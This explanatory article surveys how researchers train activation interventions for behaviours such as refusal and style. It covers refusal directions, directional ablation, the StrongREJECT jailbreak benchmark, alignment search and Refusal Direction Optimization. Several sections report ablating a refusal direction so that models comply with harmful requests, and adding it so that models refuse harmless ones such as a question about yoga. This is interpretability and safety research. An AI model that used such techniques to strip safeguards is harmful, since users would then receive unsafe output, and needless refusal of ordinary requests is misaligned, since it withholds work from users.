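# Training losses for behaviours, such as refusal or style, that no single output token marks

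## Activations, interventions and what it means to train one

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training its weights further. Another approach, called an intervention, leaves the weights alone and edits the vectors that the model computes while it runs. Researchers use interventions to find out which internal quantities cause a behaviour and to steer that behaviour, for instance by making a model more or less likely to refuse a request.

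An intervention has parameters, such as the direction in which it pushes a vector. Gradient descent can find good values for them if there is a loss, a number that falls as the wanted behaviour appears and varies smoothly enough with the parameters to show which way to adjust them. If a single word marks the behaviour, the loss can be computed from that word's probability. No single word marks refusal, because a model can decline a request in many wordings, and a reply that opens with a refusal sometimes goes on to comply. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, calls a property with no direct signature in the output an implicit feature. To train an intervention on an implicit feature, researchers either build a stand-in loss from the output or define the loss on the model's internal vectors.

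### From tokens to vectors and back

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token of the input, the token's embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ at token position $i$ as

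$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

"Attn" is attention, which brings in information from the vectors at position $i$ and at earlier positions. "MLP" is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The formula leaves out details such as normalisation. Each layer adds to the vector, and practitioners call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

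The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, and the pair of layer and position is its site. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt involves 1,600 sites, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers. Within a single run, an edit at one site can affect only the sites downstream of it, meaning those in higher layers at the same position or later ones.

### Directions, projections and two simple edits

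Many methods assume that a model represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The usual way to find the direction starts from two contrast sets of prompts, $D^+$, on which the model shows the feature, and $D^-$, on which it does not. At a chosen site one averages the activations $h(x)$ over each set and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

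This is the difference in means. The projection of an activation $h$ onto the unit-length direction $\hat{r}$ is the dot product $\hat{r}^\top h$, which researchers use as a measure of how strongly the feature is present.

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands. Two prompts that the model refuses give (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two that it answers give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The refused prompts project onto $\hat{r}$ at 7.2 and 6.8, and the answered ones at 2.2 and 1.8.

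Two edits make use of such a direction. Activation addition shifts an activation along it, with a coefficient $\alpha$ for the strength, and directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha r \qquad\qquad h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top h$$

With $\alpha = 1$, addition moves the answered prompt at (3, 0) to (6, 4), where one of the refused prompts lies. Ablation moves (6, 4) to (1.92, −1.44), whose projection is zero. The normal projection for an answered prompt in this example is 2, so ablation removes the projection rather than setting it to a typical value. Addition is also imprecise, because it moves every activation by the same amount, including one that already has a large projection.

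Kim describes addition as a change of basis, done by rotating the space so that $\hat{r}$ becomes the first axis, changing the first coordinate, and rotating back. The first and last steps don't have to be rotations, and Kim uses an invertible non-linear function and its inverse instead.

A difference in means includes every average difference between the two sets. If the refused prompts are also longer or more violent in subject, $r$ will contain some of that. The calculation doesn't separate these differences, so one has to edit the model along $r$ to see what $r$ does.

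### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues carried out that test for refusal on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a difference in means at each layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose one vector per model. A good candidate lowered refusal of harmful requests when ablated, raised refusal of harmless ones when added, and left the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged when ablated. They also excluded the layers nearest the output, because a direction there might only encode a word such as "I". Removing it would stop the model from producing the usual opening of a refusal without affecting anything more general.

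Ablating the chosen direction throughout the network cut refusals on 100 harmful requests, and the models produced unsafe text instead. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Ablation had little effect on other abilities. Arditi and colleagues built an equivalent edit into the weights and found that scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original for all but two models. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

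But the effect varied with the model and the system prompt. On HarmBench's set of harmful requests, the benchmark's classifier labelled 79.2% of the edited Qwen 7B's responses as harmful, compared with 22.6% for the edited Llama-2 7B. Llama's rate rose to 79.9% without its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines.

The post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* sketches a mechanism that would fit these results, in which early and middle layers compute whether the request calls for refusal, middle layers write the outcome along the refusal direction, and later layers use it to produce the apology. The post describes only the middle stage as reasonably well understood. Its experiments measure refusal by projecting the activations at one layer and the last prompt token onto the refusal direction, then compute the gradient of that projection with respect to activations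 in an earlier layer. This works because the projection is a smooth function of the activations, and it can be computed before the model writes a reply.

Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The method is still used. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formulas to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but sorts prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether they were harmful. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal.

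### A score for whole responses

Showing that an intervention changed refusal requires a way to measure refusal in the finished text. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They knew this was crude, so they also used a second model to judge whether the reply was harmful. In one of their examples, an edited model was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It replied that it was happy to help, then explained that the Earth is round. The phrase list doesn't count this reply as a refusal, even though the reply contains nothing harmful.

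Later experiments on refusal often use StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure jailbreaks, that is, methods of getting a model past its safety training. It consists of 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and a judge, itself a language model, that reads each prompt together with the whole response. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal ($r$ = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

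$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A response that does not refuse, and that earns 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer too vague or incoherent to be useful. A high score therefore requires the model to be both willing and able to answer. A low score can mean either that the intervention had no effect and the model still refuses, or that it damaged the model's ability to give a useful answer.

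Souly and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The average difference was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. For matching refusal phrases it was 0.580, mostly because that method gave credit to useless answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found the same gap in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), where they tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 2.7%. On one model, many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. Their judge was a different model from the one Souly and colleagues validated, and they point out that the original accuracy checks do not carry over to it. StrongREJECT scores from different judges are therefore not strictly comparable.

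A score of this kind can evaluate an intervention that has already been applied. It cannot serve directly as a loss for gradient descent, because the model generates text by selecting discrete tokens and the gradient does not pass through those selections.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Addition shifts part of an activation by a set amount, and ablation sets that part to zero. An interchange intervention replaces it with the value from another input. We run the model on a source input, store part of an activation, and substitute it for the same part while the model runs on a base input. If that part carries a certain piece of information, the model should answer the base input as though that information had come from the source.

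The difficulty is knowing which part to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), so the output is "false", and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), so the output is "true".

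Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the first hidden value carried the first input, replacing it with the source's value should change the answer to "true". The swap gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the answer stays "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap makes the two coordinates equal to the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer changes to "true". The network therefore keeps the two inputs separate along directions that don't match any single hidden unit.

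In a large model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it. Write $R$ for the rotation, $P$ for the matrix that keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the others to zero, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations. The edited activation is

$$h' = R^\top\big((I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big)$$

The researchers start with a simple algorithm that they think the model may follow. For each pair of inputs, they use this algorithm to work out the answer $y$ that the swap should produce. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the loss, while the model stays frozen.

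Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extension of the method to Alpaca, on a task whose answer is one token. The prompt asks the model to say yes if an item costs between two given amounts, and otherwise no. One hypothesis was that Alpaca first works out whether the price is above the lower bound. Suppose the base prompt gives a price of 1.00 dollar and bounds of 2.00 and 7.00, so the right answer is "No", and the source prompt gives a price above its own lower bound. Swapping that fact into the base should yield "Yes", because 1.00 is below the upper bound. The loss is then $-\log p(\text{Yes})$, which is 2.30 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The loss measures exactly the behaviour in question, and no one needs to read or judge the output.

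Alpaca solves the task 85% of the time. At the best sites, the swaps produced the predicted answer at least that often, both for this hypothesis and for one that also included the upper bound. Two rival hypotheses about the algorithm peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. A learned rotation evidently can't make every hypothesis succeed, so the high figures are some evidence for the first two. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, found that distributed alignment search did best at locating variables of this kind. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further gains from non-linear maps.

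### What one trains, and with which loss

In the Alpaca experiment, training changed a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries, and the loss was computed from the probability of one output token. The choice of what to train is separate from the choice of loss. Earlier work on interchange intervention training used the same kind of loss, but fixed the coordinates in advance and trained the network's own weights until swaps had the intended effect.

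One can also train a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues start from a random vector and improve it by gradient descent, with a loss that rewards particular target responses and a retain loss that penalises changes on harmless prompts. They then use the trained vector in the same two formulas, addition and ablation. Arditi and colleagues instead compute their direction from averages and use a loss only to compare candidates. Another option is to train a feature map, an invertible function that turns an activation into coordinates and back. The rotation is a linear feature map, and Kim's non-linear function is a more flexible one.

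Any of these interventions can be trained with a loss on the output or on downstream activations. If a non-linear map trained with a loss on activations gets a higher StrongREJECT score than a direction trained with a loss on output tokens, the gain may come from the map or from the loss. Only an experiment that holds one of them fixed can show which.

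## Behaviours that no fixed token identifies

Whether a loss on output tokens can train an intervention depends on how much the tokens reveal about the behaviour. Readers can recognise a refusal or a formal reply from its text, so Kim's claim that implicit features such as refusal and stylistic shifts "do not surface in the output" is false if read literally. When describing the experiments, Kim makes the weaker, more defensible claim that no specific token in the output shows the feature.

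### What "implicit" can mean

Let $B(y)$ be 1 if a response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A set of tokens $T$ is an output signature of the behaviour if the probability of $T$ at a known position, usually the first token of the reply, is high on prompts where $B(y)$ will be 1 and low on other prompts. A behaviour is implicit if no small set $T$, fixed in advance for all prompts, is an output signature of it. Whether a behaviour is implicit depends on the model and the range of prompts. It is also a matter of degree, because a token set may track a behaviour well in one model and badly in another.

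The word can also be read in two stronger ways. One is that only the whole response shows the feature, so no excerpt is enough to identify it. The other is that the text may not show the feature at all, as when a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests but the model answers the harmful ones anyway. Five behaviours differ in which of these readings fit them. The entries below are judgements about ordinary cases, not measurements.

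| Behaviour | Does a small, fixed token set mark it? | How much of the reply does a reader need? | Can it be absent from the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Partly, through stock openings | Often one sentence, sometimes all of it | No |
| Formality | No | Usually several sentences | No |
| Answering in French | Nearly, through common French words | A few words | No |
| Sentiment | Yes for a one-word label, no in free text | One word, or the whole text if it is ironic | No |
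| Unspoken recognition of harm | No | No amount is enough | Yes |

French is the easiest case for a token loss. Words such as "les", "est" and "une" appear in almost any French paragraph, so a loss could add up their probabilities at every position. A few tokens are ambiguous ("on" is a word in both French and English), but they hardly matter over a whole paragraph. Formality has no comparable word list, because it depends on greetings, contractions, sentence length and choice of verb together, and a single contraction doesn't make a letter informal. If a prompt asks for a sentiment label, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are enough to measure sentiment, but in a film review "brilliant" may be part of a complaint that the film is less brilliant than its trailer.

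A model's activations can indicate that a prompt is harmful even when its output does not. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and the version that developers had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Linear classifiers trained on the vectors that each attention or MLP step adds to the residual stream could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and the further training brought no systematic improvement. In all 18 pairs, however, the MLP steps pushed the output more strongly towards refusal words on harmful prompts after the further training. Some jailbreaks seem to exploit the gap between detecting harm and refusing. With prompts from two automated attack methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, the activations still carried part of the harmfulness signal, but the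 push towards refusal was weak and the models often complied.

A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so its success alone is not enough to show "recognition". Weng and colleagues copied attention updates from runs on harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones. Out of 100 harmless requests, Qwen3-8B then refused 39 instead of 11, and Gemma4-12B refused 58 instead of 14. Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 with or without the copied updates. So in some models the information does affect what the model writes. But when such a model gives an ordinary, helpful answer to a harmful request, no loss on that answer can reveal whether the information was there. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on the personal website Oliver's Notes, makes the general point that "the model knows X" is a claim about a particular way of reading the activations.

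A loss on activations is the only option for recognition that does not show in the text. Refusal and style are visible in the text, so the argument for using activations to train them depends on the narrower claim that no fixed tokens mark them.

### The argument against token losses

Kim gives this argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

- On the output side, a loss that gradient descent can use has to be a smooth function of token probabilities.
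- Whether the model has refused depends on the response that it actually writes.
- No fixed set of tokens is both necessary and sufficient for a refusal.
- So no loss on the probabilities of fixed tokens is equivalent to the behaviour.

The need for smoothness rules out less than it may seem to. Write $\theta$ for the intervention's parameters and $x$ for the prompt. The probability that the model refuses is

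$$\rho(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, B(y), \qquad p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is a smooth function of token probabilities, but it runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about $8 \times 10^{25}$ responses of just five tokens, and someone would have to judge each of them. One can instead estimate the gradient of $\rho$ from sampled responses, or train on a few complete target responses. The argument doesn't rule out either option, because it applies only to losses on a fixed set of tokens.

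A surrogate objective can be useful without being equivalent to the behaviour, but it has to improve when the behaviour becomes more common, and keep doing so under whatever changes the optimiser finds. For a surrogate based on chosen tokens, coverage is the share of refusals that contain those tokens, and precision is the share of responses containing them that are refusals. Coverage would be 100% if the tokens were necessary for refusal, and precision would be 100% if they were sufficient. Poor coverage matters most when training a model not to refuse, because it can drop the tokens and refuse in other words. Poor precision matters most when training a model to refuse, because it can produce the tokens and then answer the request.

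### How well "I can't" tracks refusal

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studies how individual training examples change refusal, which required a continuous measure of refusal. The paper uses the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins its reply with "I can't". The phrase has three tokens, so its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, if the model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, then "can" 0.8 and then "'t" 0.95, the phrase has a probability of 0.684 and a log-probability of −0.38. Because the apostrophe can be straight or curly, the paper adds the probabilities of the two versions before taking the logarithm.

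To check the measure, they generated complete responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used a language model and human review to label each response as a refusal or an answer. The model refused 3,516 prompts. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of these refusals. The other 420 or so may include replies that redirect the user, decline only part of the request or correct its premise, since the labelling scheme also counts these as refusals.

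The log-probability was a worse predictor, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.764 on a balanced validation sample. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Random scores would give 0.5, and the log-probability ranked nearly one pair in four in the wrong order.

The two figures are compatible because the 88% describes refusals only. It contains no information about how likely "I can't" was on the prompts that the model answered, whereas AUROC depends on both groups. Suppose, to simplify, that the score is either high or low, and that it is high on 88% of refused prompts and on a fraction $q$ of answered ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

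$$\frac{1 + 0.88 - q}{2}$$

This is 0.94 if $q$ is zero and 0.764 if $q$ is about 0.35. A phrase can therefore open most refusals and still predict refusal only moderately well if it is also fairly likely on many prompts that the model answers.

An overlap of 35% is large, however. The precision that Habibi and colleagues report implies that the average probability of "I can't" on harmless prompts was only about 0.006, so most of the overlap would have to come from harmful requests that the model answered. They also fitted a regression that predicts the phrase's log-probability from the model's activations. The cut-off that best separated refusals from answers was close to −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They take this to mean that the phrase is improbable even on prompts that the model refuses, yet elsewhere they report an average probability of 0.631 on harmful prompts. Part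 of the discrepancy may arise because the cut-off applies to the regression's predictions and not to measured probabilities. Until someone resolves it, 0.764 is best treated as a rough figure.

Training can also strengthen an output signature. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals they had edited to begin with "I can't provide this." The average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts rose from 0.631 to 0.983. On a smaller set of 100 harmful prompts, a judge model counted 74 refusals before training and 97 after. The probability of the phrase was therefore about eleven percentage points below the judged refusal rate before training and close to it afterwards. So how well a token loss works for refusal depends partly on how uniformly the model's developers worded its refusals.

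### Log-odds over sets of tokens

A measure with more tokens can cover more wordings. Weng and colleagues choose a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ and a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$ and compute, from the logits $z$,

$$\log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c} = \log \frac{P(\mathcal{R})}{P(\mathcal{C})}$$

The equality holds because both sums have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. If the refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and the compliance tokens 0.2, the log-odds are $\log 3$, or 1.10. The measure is smooth. One can also compute it from an earlier activation by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix. Weng and colleagues did this to find which steps add support for refusal.

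The choice of tokens is the weak point. Besides a hand-picked set, Weng and colleagues tried one based on the approach of Arditi and colleagues, which starts from typical refusal phrases. For the three models in this comparison, that set contained only the token "I". They also derived sets for each model from the first eight tokens of about 290 responses, ranking tokens by how much more often they occurred in refusals than in answers. The top three refusal tokens were "'t", "I" and "can" for Llama-3.1-8B, "I", "cannot" and "instructions" for Qwen3-8B, and "I", "or" and "'m" for Qwen3-14B. The compliance tokens included "Here", "The" and "of". Words like "or" and "of" have little to do with safety, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may mix refusal with the model's habits of phrasing.

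Their main conclusions mostly held when the token set changed. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and token set, for example, MLP steps contributed more to refusal than attention steps did. But the size of the effect varied considerably with the tokens chosen, and the total MLP contribution at the start of Qwen3-8B's answers ranged from 12.3 to 21.9. This variation is tolerable when comparing parts of a frozen model. Training is a harder test of a token set, because an optimiser can raise the probability of "Here" without making the rest of the response more helpful. Compliance is also harder than refusal to identify from a reply's first tokens, because a helpful reply can begin with almost anything the request calls for. This matters for Kim's experiment, where the target is compliance with requests that the model would normally refuse.

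### Openings that do not lead to a refusal

The most direct evidence on sufficiency comes from a different kind of refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model sometimes declined, nearly always beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff", but more often it gave a confident wrong answer. Kazei fitted a linear classifier to late-layer activations at the last prompt token to separate questions the model would decline from those it would get wrong. Adding the classifier's direction to a single activation, just before the model began to write, gave almost complete control over the first word.

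Replies that opened with a refusal word often weren't refusals. Kazei tested 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. With a push about 0.9 times the typical length of an activation, 97% of the replies opened with a refusal word, but only 30% were refusals. Doubling the push raised the share of refusal openings to 100%, but the share of refusals stayed at 30%. In the other cases, the model wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then stated an answer. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, the largest push gave every reply a refusal opening, but 53% of the replies still contained the correct answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations also produced refusals on about a third of the questions the model had originally answered wrongly.

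Kazei also used a token loss, training only a vector to raise the log-probability of refusal openings. This is the procedure argued against above. The trained vector changed the first word with smaller pushes than the classifier's direction needed, but the share of actual refusals levelled off at the same point.

The opening was closer to being a necessary condition for refusal than a sufficient one. When Kazei pushed in the opposite direction on questions that the model had declined, refusal openings disappeared, 77% of the replies became wrong answers and 17% remained refusals. After a gentler push, 23% of replies still had refusal openings but 40% were refusals, so the model sometimes declined using different wording. In this model, a loss on openings would remove refusals far more reliably than it would create them.

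The samples are small and come from a small model that also graded its own replies, though a second model agreed when it regraded them blind. The gap also varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, while pushes no larger than a typical activation turned 30 to 40%. Declining for lack of knowledge may not work like refusing for safety, and Kazei did not test whether the two share a direction.

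### Refusal openings and the refusal direction

A response's opening words are an imperfect guide to whether it is a refusal, and two studies give reason to doubt that the refusal direction inside the model is independent of those words.

Kazei passed the classifier's direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to see which tokens it favours. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and the eleventh was "there", the second most common opening of a refusal. The direction near the output therefore mostly encodes the choice of first word. This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' precaution of excluding the last layers from their search. The result doesn't show what a direction from the middle of the network contains.

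Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked at the middle layers of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and asked where the refusal direction comes from. Developers train refusal by showing the model harmful prompts paired with refusals and lowering the cross-entropy on the refusal's tokens. Consider only the first token, $r$. Let $h$ be the last-layer activation that predicts it, $w_v$ the vector by which the output matrix scores token $v$, and $p_v$ the probability of that token. The gradient is

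$$\nabla_h\big(-\log p_r\big) = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_r$$

A gradient descent step moves $h$ towards $w_r$ and away from a weighted average of the tokens that the model currently predicts. Every example pushes $h$ towards the same $w_r$ if all refusals in the training data begin with "I", but the pushes spread over more directions if the openings vary. Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions the pushes are spread across. For the first-token targets, it equals one divided by the frequency of the most common opening, so it is 1 when all refusals start with the same token and 4 when four openings are equally common.

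Training changes weights rather than activations, so Labunets also took small training steps and measured how the activations moved. Steps on refusals shifted the activations at layer 7 of 16 towards the refusal side of the difference-in-means direction, while steps on compliant responses or random English words shifted them the other way. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of these shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, where 1 would mean they lie on the same line and 0 would mean they are perpendicular.

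Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. Each run stopped once the model refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations behind refusal spread over more directions, and ablating the single difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals.

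The wording of the training data therefore helps shape a direction that researchers usually treat as a representation of refusal itself. In a model with uniform refusals, a loss on projections onto that direction may partly reward or penalise a stock opening, even in a layer far from the output. But first-token training explains only part of this direction. Labunets also compared the directions in which activations varied beyond the average shift. In the last layer, these overlapped more for refusals than for the comparison texts. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the model was learning to refuse. These results all come from one model with about a billion parameters.

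## Output-based losses over whole responses

The argument against token losses doesn't apply to a loss on a whole target response chosen separately for each prompt. Kim claims that no direct output objective is available for features such as refusal and style, but then compares the non-linear intervention with a method that uses one, Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO). In RDO, Wollschläger and colleagues train a direction on target responses. The two methods reach comparable StrongREJECT scores, so the claim can't mean that output losses never work. The remaining questions are what these losses require and what an intervention learns from them.

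The simplest loss of this kind is the cross-entropy on a target response $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p;\,x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the model receives the target's earlier tokens rather than tokens it generated itself. One forward pass therefore gives the probability of every token in the target, and there is no sampling step to block the gradient.

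### Refusal Direction Optimization

RDO starts from a random vector $r$ and combines three losses, which match the criteria that Arditi and colleagues used to choose a direction: its effect on harmful prompts when ablated, on harmless prompts when added, and on harmless prompts when ablated. Let $x_h$ be a harmful prompt with a target answer $a$, and $x_s$ a harmless prompt with a target refusal $b$ and an ordinary answer $c$. Write $p$ for the unedited model, and $p_{\text{abl}}$ and $p_{\text{add}}$ for the model with $r$ ablated or added. The losses are

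$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} = \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{abl}};\,x_h,a), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{add}};\,x_s,b)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_s, c_{<i})\,\log\frac{p(v \mid x_s, c_{<i})}{p_{\text{abl}}(v \mid x_s, c_{<i})}$$

where $I$ is the set of token positions in the ordinary answer and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037. If the edited model gives them 0.5 each, it is 0.368.

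Wollschläger and colleagues minimised the total loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$, on 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless prompts, rescaling $r$ to unit length after each step. Both cross-entropy terms mattered in a test on Llama 3 8B that varied the balance between them. When the direction was trained with the addition loss alone, ablating it succeeded on only 20% of harmful prompts. The success rate stayed above 80% with any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 on the addition loss and the rest on the ablation loss.

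They compared RDO with the difference in means on seven models, using JailbreakBench's harmful requests and a judge model. When they ablated the direction to remove refusal, training brought no average gain, with a mean success rate of 71.9% for RDO and 72.1% for the difference in means. When they instead subtracted the direction at one layer, RDO averaged 69.9% and the difference in means 65.9%. RDO's training did not include subtraction, so this advantage is modest evidence that its benefits extend beyond the edits used in training.

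The clearer gain was in side effects: RDO reduced the damage that ablation does to TruthfulQA scores in all seven models.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unedited | Difference in means ablated | RDO direction ablated | Share of the drop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
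| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

Wollschläger and colleagues summarise this as an average error reduction of 40%, the mean of the last column. "Error" here means the drop from the unedited model's score, not the number of questions the edited models got wrong.

The retain loss probably accounts for much of this improvement, since averaging activations involves no such constraint. On Qwen 2.5 3B, raising its weight to as much as 4 reduced the damage to benchmark scores while only slightly lowering success on harmful prompts. Above 4, success fell sharply. The retain loss is itself an output loss, and it doesn't require a definition of refusal.

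More than one direction can minimise these losses. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained sets of perpendicular directions, applying the same losses to random mixtures of them. In every model they found sets of up to five directions whose mixtures removed refusal, although the weakest mixtures became less effective as the sets grew. A low output loss therefore does not prove that training has found the direction the model normally uses. They note that they trained all the directions on the same targets, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

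### Where the targets come from

RDO computes its loss on the model's output, but the target outputs come from an earlier intervention on activations. A model that refuses harmful requests does not produce example answers to them, so Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means direction and let the model write 30 tokens as the target answer. To get target refusals, they added the same direction on harmless prompts. They also used this direction to set the layer at which to add $r$ and the strength of the addition. They chose among the last 20 training steps with the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues.

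This dependence is partly a matter of convenience. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that any effective attack could supply the targets, and people or a less restricted model could write them. They chose the model's own text because models differ in how they refuse and answer. But the choice limits what RDO can show about implicit features. The loss requires either examples of the behaviour or a way to elicit it. Even the starting direction can be hard to find. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token position gave a difference in means that passed the selection tests.

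The targets are also only thirty tokens long, or about two sentences, so a response can match them perfectly by starting to answer and then break off to refuse. The success rates above come from responses of up to 512 tokens, so the training did carry over to longer text. Reproducing the method has been harder. Kim ran the official code on Qwen 2.5 7B and got a StrongREJECT score of 0.020 for the version that shifts activations along the direction, then left it out of the comparison as unreliable. Wollschläger and colleagues report a success rate of 74.8% for that version on the same benchmark and model family.

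Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are a harder case. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested the multi-direction extension of RDO on Qwen 3 models, which reason this way. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ablating one trained direction succeeded on 52% of harmful requests, compared with 51% for the difference-in-means direction. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 23% and 7%. Ablating five trained directions on that model succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 73% for five directions from Winninger's own method, which fits a classifier to activations.

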